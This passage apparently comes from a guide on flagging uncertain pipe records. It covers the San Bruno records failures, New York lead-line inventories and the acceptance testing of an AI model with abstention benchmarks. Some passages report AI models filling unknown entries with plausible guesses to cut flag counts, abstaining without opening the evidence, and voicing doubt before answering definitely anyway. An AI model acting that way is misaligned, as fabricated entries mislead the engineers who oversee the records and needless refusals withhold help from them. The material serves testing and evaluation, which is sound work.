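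Each sentence of the better reply is still accurate when copied alone. That is a useful test for any flag, since the writer can't control which part people will copy.

The wording also affects the next model that reads the register, as the tests by Shah and colleagues showed with the words "in force".

### The pipe at San Bruno

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The gas ignited, eight people died and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told investigators that the pipe was seamless, although it had visibly split along a seam. In *Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts*, written for the staff of the state regulator, Felts (2012) traces this statement to PG&E's geographic information system, its database of pipeline details.

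PG&E's drawings contained the same mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the as-built drawings marked the pipe as seamless, although the ruptured section consisted of welded pieces, some only about four feet long (quoted in California Public Utilities Commission, 2011). Checking the database against the drawings would therefore have made the wrong entry look correct.

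The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) attributes the accident to poor quality control in 1956, when PG&E installed a badly welded section, and to a safety programme that failed to find it. The wrong entry did not itself cause the rupture, but the programme relied on the database, and an engineer who reads "seamless" there has little reason to look for a bad seam. In a letter to PG&E, *Safety Recommendation* (2011), the NTSB wrote that the database did not contain complete and accurate information and that PG&E did not require it to.

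When the regulator's staff asked how many miles of pipeline had at least one assumed or unknown value, PG&E answered about 5,324, which was its entire transmission system. That figure may make the problem sound worse than it was, because one such value was enough for a mile to count. Yip-Kikugawa (2015), in *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision*, a judge's draft ruling on PG&E's records, reports the company's reply that many of the gaps concerned the manufacturer's name or the depth of cover. PG&E also argued that it had based its assumptions on what it was buying when it installed the pipe.

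PG&E was able to list its assumed and blank values for every segment. Such a list probably wouldn't have exposed the "seamless" entry, which didn't look like a guess because it agreed with the drawings. A utility that flags only blanks and estimates would miss this kind of error.

The ruling also describes how mistakes spread. In the 1990s, PG&E filled the database from older survey sheets that it accepted as accurate, and then stopped updating the sheets. It argued that other companies did the same and that its staff had made random checks. Yip-Kikugawa replied that PG&E had decades to compare the database with the original files, and concluded that it could not operate the pipelines safely with the inaccurate, missing and assumed data.

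PG&E often reused old pipe, and according to the regulator's staff, the database treated the installation date as the date of manufacture. A pipe made in 1929 and reinstalled in 1965 would appear to date from 1965. From the known ranges of dates, Yip-Kikugawa calculated that a segment could be up to 54 years older than the database showed.

The reasons for a correction can also go missing from the record. From 1978, PG&E's records gave the section of pipeline that includes San Bruno a maximum pressure of 390 pounds per square inch. In 2003 somebody crossed out that figure in a log and wrote 400, citing readings from 1968. PG&E later said 390 had been a mistake. Felts found no record that the company had validated the limit before lowering it in 1978, which made it harder to judge whether raising it again was right. This is another reason for a register to keep its history, including the evidence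 for each change.

It also takes much less work to add the columns before digitizing the records. When PG&E added a column for reused pipe after the accident, it had already scanned and catalogued more than 2.2 million documents. The scans were unsearchable images, so someone would have had to reopen them one at a time to fill in the column.

### Traceable, verifiable and complete

In January 2011 the NTSB urged PG&E to search for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records of its pipelines in populated areas, and to pressure-test the pipes if it could not find those records. The federal pipeline regulator defined the three words in a 2012 Federal Register notice. The definitions also work reasonably well for water pipes.

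| Term | Definition | Applied to 14 Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The record links clearly to original information about the pipe. | The 1948 card may qualify. A register entry typed from it needs supporting documents, because the typist may have made a mistake. |
| Verifiable | A separate document confirms the information. | An invoice for the copper pipe would help. A map drawn from the card would not. |
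| Complete | Somebody finished the record, as a signature or date shows, and it identifies a particular pipe. | A card with an empty material box fails. |

If the records are unknown or unknowable, the notice calls for a more conservative approach. It also lists physical checks, such as measuring the steel's strength, for operators whose documents don't meet the standard.

These tests catch bad paperwork better than they catch later changes. A signed card from 1948 with a matching invoice could pass all three, even though a crew put in plastic in 1987. So the register still needs a column for the date of the last inspection.

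The current federal rules for gas pipelines also make use of digs that happen for other reasons. *Material Verification* (St. Germain, 2023), a federal trainer's presentation on those rules, lists "opportunistic digs" alongside the standard for records. A water utility could do the same if its flags were searchable. Before a crew dug up Mill Street to repair a valve, the planner could look up the open flags nearby and ask the crew to check those pipes as well.

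### One answer for 43,215 addresses

New York State's published inventory lists a material for each water service line and the method the utility used to determine it, such as old records, an excavation or a predictive model, so readers can check whether the inventory shows the uncertainty in a prediction. In August 2026, *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* examined the 153 localities that had used a model for at least 100 addresses. In 75 of them, all of the locality's model-based entries had the same value.

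A single value can be correct, for example in a town with no lead pipes. The author therefore compared these entries with each locality's own physical checks. In 68 of the 75, the checks were consistent with the entries or were too few to tell. In the other seven, the checks conflicted with the entries. No model-based entry there listed lead, although crews had checked at least 200 other lines and found lead in at least 1% of them.

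Five of the seven are the boroughs of New York City, which belong to one water system. In the sixth, East Rochester, none of the 472 model-based entries listed a lead line, although crews found lead in almost 10% of the 557 lines they dug up. The last, Troy, is weak evidence because its crews found so little lead that 187 lines, the number its model classified, would have contained none by chance about one time in eighteen.

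All 43,215 model-based entries in New York City read "Known Other", the label for a lead-free pipe of unnamed material. The city also had the value "Unknown" available and used it for 121,779 other addresses. The author gives three possible explanations:

- The model was confident and wrong.
- The city sent crews to the lines the model was unsure about, and listed the model as the method only for lines it had cleared.
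- The reporting software discarded the model's uncertainty before the city filed the inventory.

Sending crews to the doubtful lines would be a sensible use of a model, and it could explain why the remaining entries never read "Lead" or "Unknown". But a reader of the inventory can't tell whether this happened or the model was wrong. The author accepts that software may have replaced "Copper" with "Known Other", but doubts that this alone explains why "Unknown" never appears.

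The audit can't establish the model's error rate because only 66 addresses in the state, one of them in New York City, have both a prediction and a physical check. It therefore compares different houses, and those the model cleared are much newer, with a median construction year of 1984, compared with about 1930 for those that crews checked. The audit is still good evidence that the inventory records no uncertainty.

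An older copy of the inventory shows a more definite problem. In June 2025, the city's model-based entries covered only the customer's part of each line. By August 2026, the public part had the same value as the customer's part at every address. The author concludes that the city copied the entries to the public part, although the model's output was for a different pipe with a different owner. A flag column that named the part of the line would have made the error easy to spot.

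### Vocabularies that leave room for doubt

Engineers who map buried utilities already label their data by how they obtained it. Under guidelines from the American Society of Civil Engineers, level D data comes from records or conversations, and level C adds a survey of visible features such as valve covers. Level B data comes from a survey with instruments, like the one in South Dakota, and level A requires exposing the line and measuring its position. According to the National Academies' *Encouraging Innovation in Locating and Characterizing Underground Utilities* (2009), a registered professional must take responsibility for the data before it receives a level.

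The letter can stay with the line from one drawing to the next, which a warning in a chat can't do. It also addresses a problem described in the same report, that rough field marks look more accurate than they are once somebody transfers them to a digital plan. But the levels describe how the data was collected, not how likely it is to be wrong. Level D data could be 97% right in one town and 70% right in another, and a level A measurement becomes outdated if somebody moves the pipe.

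Federal rules for water pipes use categories of material instead. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Statewide Service Line Inventory Data* lists them as lead, galvanized requiring replacement, lead status unknown and non-lead. A line counts as unknown if the material of either part is missing from the record. In January 2026, the state's inventory had 587,576 unknown lines, or 5.9% of the total.

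The rules also give an entry of "unknown" a practical consequence. If a galvanized pipe is downstream of a pipe of unknown material, the utility must treat the galvanized pipe as requiring replacement.

However, the category is a poor fit for a doubtful entry. Listing 14 Mill Street as non-lead hides the doubt, while listing it as unknown loses the word "copper", which may still be right. New York's list is better because it has eight values, including "Unknown but could be lead" and "Unknown but unlikely lead". Even these don't include a reason or probability, so a utility would still need the flag columns in its own register, whatever it reports to the state.

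### Clearing flags without checking pipes

The 2037 deadline gives utilities a strong incentive to get rid of unknowns, and a prediction costs far less than an excavation. The New York audit also notes that a utility has little reason to pay for checks that could invalidate an inventory it has already filed. State guidance says that a model's output typically needs physical verification, with some exceptions, but 23 of the 153 localities had not physically checked any lines.

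A language model could make this worse. If a manager asks it to reduce the number of unknowns, it can fill every blank with a plausible material in an afternoon. The register should therefore allow a flag to be closed only with new evidence about that pipe, such as an inspection or a completed work order. The assistant can suggest closing a flag, but a named person should approve the change, and the old flag should stay in the history.

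Leaving a flag without a deadline is also risky. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the federal regulator, noted that no rule required pipeline operators to replace missing or assumed values by a particular date. PG&E's database listed the San Bruno pipe as seamless until the day of the accident. A review date for each flag would help, provided that "still unknown" is an acceptable result, because otherwise the date becomes another reason to guess.

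### Too many flags

People stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. In DeWitt, New York, 97% of the 2,033 model-based entries carry a warning that the pipe could be lead. The warnings may accurately reflect what the utility knows, but they don't help a crew decide where to dig. PG&E would have had the same problem if it had flagged every mile with an assumed value, since a missing manufacturer's name would have triggered the same warning as a doubtful seam. A flag should therefore apply to a single value, such as the seam type, rather than to the whole pipe.

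Showing fewer flags means missing more errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 copper cards, warning only about those with a later contract would cut false alarms from 750 to 75 but miss 150 of the 250 wrong cards.

The utility can avoid much of this trade-off by storing a flag for every card and interrupting people only when the flag matters for the job, using the break-even rule for inspections as the threshold. Nobody has inspected the pipes on the 825 cards without a later contract, and about 18% of such cards are wrong. One note at the top of a list can give this shared reason for doubt, as long as each entry still reads "not inspected" when somebody copies it.

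## Testing the finished system

Careful wording and a well-designed register are of little use if the flags are on the wrong records. Before relying on its assistant, a utility should run an acceptance test with a pass mark agreed in advance. The correct answers for the test have to come from inspecting the pipes themselves.

### The test, step by step

1. The utility picks whole streets that it kept out of training and draws a random sample of their records.
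2. The assistant answers the same question about each record three times, and the utility stores the replies.
3. Crews inspect both parts of each line without knowing which records the assistant flagged.
4. The utility repeats some questions with matched files, which differ only in whether they contain evidence against the card.
5. It compares the assistant's flags with those of a simple rule, such as "flag everything older than ten years".

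If the utility stores the assistant's replies before anybody digs, the crew's paperwork can't be in the files the assistant used. Crews shouldn't see the flags, because they might look harder for lead where they expect to find it. If the utility needs real cases to set how readily the assistant flags a card, it should take them from a separate sample, or the test result will look too good.

Repeated runs matter because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI agents on questions about satellite data. For the six best agents, 35% of wrong answers were to questions that the same agent answered correctly in another run.

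A matched pair should count as correct only if the assistant flags the file with the contrary evidence and leaves the other alone. An assistant that flags everything then gets no pairs right, and one that flags at random gets at most a quarter. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scored 263 pairs of tasks this way. In each pair, an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, 17 models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of the time. They got both versions right in 45.7% of pairs on average, and no model reached 60%.

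A good test also includes a harmless change, such as adding a contract for a different street, to see how often the flag changes for no good reason. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by deleting a random 5% of the clear images. This shouldn't have affected the answers, but about 12% of the previously correct ones became wrong.

### A worked result

Suppose the utility tests 1,000 copper cards and crews find that 250 are wrong. The assistant had flagged 200 of the wrong cards and 150 of the correct ones.

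| | Card is wrong | Card is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 600 | 650 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of wrong cards that the assistant flagged, is 200 ÷ 250, or 80%. Precision, the share of flags that were justified, is 200 ÷ 350, or 57%. Of the unflagged cards, 50 ÷ 650, or 7.7%, are wrong, compared with 25% of all cards.

The assistant's precision of 57% is no better than that of the simplest rule from the earlier odds example, which flags every card with a later renewal contract. But the assistant finds twice as many wrong cards. The table below compares the two with cruder rules, assuming that every flag leads to a $250 inspection that reveals the truth and that every missed error costs either $1,000 or $4,000.

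| Rule | Cards flagged | Recall | Wrong among the unflagged | Total cost, $1,000 per error | Total cost, $4,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0% | 25% | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flag cards with a later contract | 175 | 40% | 18% | $193,750 | $643,750 |
| Assistant | 350 | 80% | 7.7% | $137,500 | $287,500 |
| Flag everything older than ten years | 1,000 | 100% | none left | $250,000 | $250,000 |

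All of these cards are from the 1940s, so the ten-year rule flags every one. The assistant is much cheaper than the rule at $1,000 per error, but the rule is cheaper at $4,000. This is because at $4,000, inspection is worth its cost whenever a card has more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong, and even the cards the assistant passed are above that. A utility that looked only at recall and precision would not see that the cheaper option depends on the cost of an error.

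For records of mixed ages, such as office floor plans, a fairer comparison is a rule that flags the oldest 350. The utility can also compare the assistant with random flags. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of finance exam questions, made this comparison for a detector of questions that lack information needed to answer them. A model that answered only the questions the detector passed was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% when it skipped the same number at random. Simple baselines can also expose weak systems. Two of the twelve agents in EarthRecord scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

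As with the renewal contract, a flag is less likely to be correct where wrong cards are rarer. With the same flag rates, the assistant's precision would be 17% in a town where 5% of cards are wrong. A test with equal numbers of sound and divergent records therefore overstates the precision the flags will have in use. The detector in *FinExam-10K* had a precision of 65% on a roughly balanced sample, but it flagged 53% of the answerable questions. With the benchmark's natural mix, in which about a quarter of questions lack context, its precision would be about 39%. Matched pairs are good for testing how the assistant responds to evidence, but the utility needs the random sample to estimate precision.

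### When zero missed flags means something

An assistant may miss nothing in a small test. If it really misses a share $m$ of divergent records, the chance that it flags all $n$ of those in the test is

$(1-m)^n$.

If a test contains only ten wrong records, an assistant that misses a quarter of such records will still flag all ten about one time in eighteen. Flagging all $n$ wrong records in a test rules out a miss rate of $m$ with 95% confidence only if $(1-m)^n$ is 5% or less. Only wrong records count towards $n$, so the number of inspections needed depends on the share of records that are wrong.

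| Miss rate to rule out | Divergent records needed, all flagged | Inspections if 25% of cards are wrong | Inspections if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 56 | 280 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 116 | 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 236 | 1,180 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 1,196 | 5,980 |

The inspection figures are averages, so any one sample may contain fewer divergent records than the utility hoped. Zero misses in $n$ cases roughly rules out a miss rate above $3/n$. The EPA-style audit of 341 lines that found 17 errors would be too small to support a strong claim, because an assistant that flagged all 17 could still be missing up to 16% of wrong cards.

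The test cases also have to be separate. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (2026) describes a method that was right on all 71 questions it answered in a test set. Some were repeats, so the paper counted only the 65 distinct questions, which gave a 95% interval of 94.5% to 100% for accuracy. Three runs on one card likewise count as one case. Ten houses covered by the same 1987 contract count as more than one case but fewer than ten.

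### Doubting memory and doubting a card

Public benchmarks cost much less than digging and can help a utility reject a poor model early. *AbstentionBench* has separate categories for missing information and outdated facts. For outdated facts, it draws on FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs, and compares the answers from October 2024 with those from December 2024. If an answer changed, a model whose training ended earlier should abstain.

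Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the abstention rate fell from 66% to 46% for one pair and from 71% to 43% for the other. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A utility should therefore score the reply that the engineer sees, not the reasoning behind it.

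*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer group of open models, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models usually detected the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. Penalizing the extra reasoning during training improved abstention by 14.7% on average with little loss of accuracy. The weakness therefore probably comes less from reasoning itself than from training that rewards the model for always reaching an answer.

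The scores of later models on outdated facts are hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues tested three on FreshQA:

| Model | Abstains when the answer has changed | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 82% |

Gemini 3 looks the worst at abstaining but is the most accurate. One likely reason is that the benchmark's labels date from 2024. A model trained later may give the new, correct answer, which the benchmark then scores as a failure to abstain.

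Even with up-to-date labels, FreshQA would test only whether a model treats its own memory as possibly wrong, but the Mill Street assistant has to do this with a document it is given. The judge in *AbstentionBench* also accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's training cutoff, so a model could get credit for a stock warning.

### A habit of abstaining or a response to evidence

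A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents ArcticAbstain, a benchmark designed to measure how often a model abstains separately from whether it abstains when it should. It contains 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question comes in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both include the option to abstain.

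Eight models answered each version three times. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, although the models' usual abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. These four show the variety:

| Model | Abstains, right answer present | Abstains, right answer removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 points |
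| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 points |

A test that used only the version without the right answer would rank Claude Sonnet 5 above Claude Fable 5.1. But Sonnet abstained almost as often when the right answer was there, so its caution looks mostly like a general tendency to abstain. Only Astra and Fable showed a statistically significant change between versions after correction for testing eight models.

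The small average doesn't prove that models ignore evidence, because the models tested had no documents. A model that didn't know the finding couldn't tell that the right answer was missing, much like an assistant with two identical cards. In addition, software wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

Models can respond much more strongly when the missing evidence is something they can look for. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents scientific data to analyse, then withdrew the data needed for the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the option to report insufficient data. It never did so when the data was intact, but did so in 59% of runs after the withdrawal. This result is encouraging for blank cards and missing documents, which also leave a visible gap, but it is less relevant to a card that looks complete and is wrong.

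The equivalent measure for pipes is the applicability gap between matched files. The worked result can't provide this measure because its wrong and sound cards differed in more than one document.

### Almost always right, and almost never answering

A model can achieve near-perfect accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about recent financial events, using multiple-choice questions and no documents. Given the option to abstain on 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra did so 96.4% of the time. It was right in 98.4% of the only about 190 replies where it gave an answer.

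When Astra had to choose one of the four options, it was right 53.8% of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, it had the answer to about 38% of the questions, yet it answered fewer than 4% when it was allowed to abstain. Some of the abstentions were sensible, since its financial knowledge largely ended by June and a third of the questions were about later months, but it also abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly.

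An assistant that treated pipe cards this way would mark 36 cards in 1,000 as reliable and leave crews to check the other 964. Its error rate would look excellent, but it would save almost no digging. A supplier that advertises 98% accuracy should therefore also report how many questions the model answered, as Thakur and colleagues did in the Minecraft test.

FinCutBench doesn't show what Astra would do if it could see a card. A model also can't add a flag to its answer when the questions about share prices are multiple-choice.

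### When the record changes and the ground does not

EarthRecord is closer to the problem of physical records. Agents use up to four decades of raw satellite data for 56 places to answer questions about how the land has changed. Some questions can't be answered because there are too few clear images, so agents can reply that the evidence is insufficient.

Three GPT models abstained far too often. On 41 answerable questions that required mapping changes on the ground from images, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer in 46% to 67% of runs. When they did answer, they were right in 85% to 98% of runs. In most of the runs where they abstained, they never opened an image. The same models abstained every time on the 12 questions that lacked evidence, so a test with only unanswerable questions would have given them a perfect score.

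A pipe assistant could make the same mistake by reporting that the file is inconclusive before opening the 1987 contract. The acceptance test should therefore record which documents the assistant opened and what it replied.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, in which an agent trusts a bad record. For 22 questions, they altered one satellite's data and left the other satellites' data unchanged. The land had not changed, and an agent could detect every alteration by comparing satellites. Even so, 53.5% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Among the wrong runs in those cases, only 21% reported the break in the data and 3.5% blamed the instrument. One agent noted that a second satellite's data didn't match but still reported a decline in vegetation.

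This is good evidence that capable agents may fail to cross-check a record unless told to. It doesn't give an error rate for pipe cards, because most of the alterations rescaled a long series of measurements, while a card usually has one entry and may have nothing to compare it with. The researchers also took the answer key from the satellite data, global maps and their own reading of the images, without visiting the 56 places, which is a weaker standard than an excavation.

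### Monitoring after the test

Once the assistant is in use, the utility uses the crew's finding from each inspection to correct the register entry and update the divergence rate for similar cards. The finding can also become a training or test example. As in the acceptance test, the utility should store each flag before the inspection.

These results are biased because crews inspect flagged cards more often. For example, they might check 245 of the 350 flagged cards and 65 of the 650 others, choosing at random within each group.

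| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Inspected | 245 | 65 | 310 |
| Found wrong | 140 | 5 | 145 |
| Cards that each inspection represents | 1.43 | 10 | |
| Estimated wrong cards | 200 | 50 | 250 |

Without a correction, the utility would conclude that 47% of its cards are wrong (145 of 310) and that the assistant catches 97% of them (140 of 145). Both figures are far too high. The utility should weight each inspection by the number of cards it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number inspected in that group. The estimates then return to 25% and 80%.

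If crews inspect only flagged cards, the assistant will appear to catch every error, and no weighting can correct for that. Even 65 inspections of unflagged cards are rather few. With 5 errors among them, the 95% interval for the error rate in unflagged cards runs from about 3% to 17%, so recall could be roughly 65% to 90%. The utility should set aside money each year for random checks of unflagged cards.

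Retraining requires the same weights. A model trained on the 310 inspections without them would learn that almost half of all copper cards are wrong, and its warnings would be far too strong. The utility should also keep setting aside the results from some streets for testing.

Precision can fall even if the assistant hasn't got worse, because as crews correct the wrong cards, fewer remain and a larger share of new flags will be false. Li and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without changing its name. A utility that uses an outside service should therefore keep the files and field results from the acceptance test and repeat the test after any announced update, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones.
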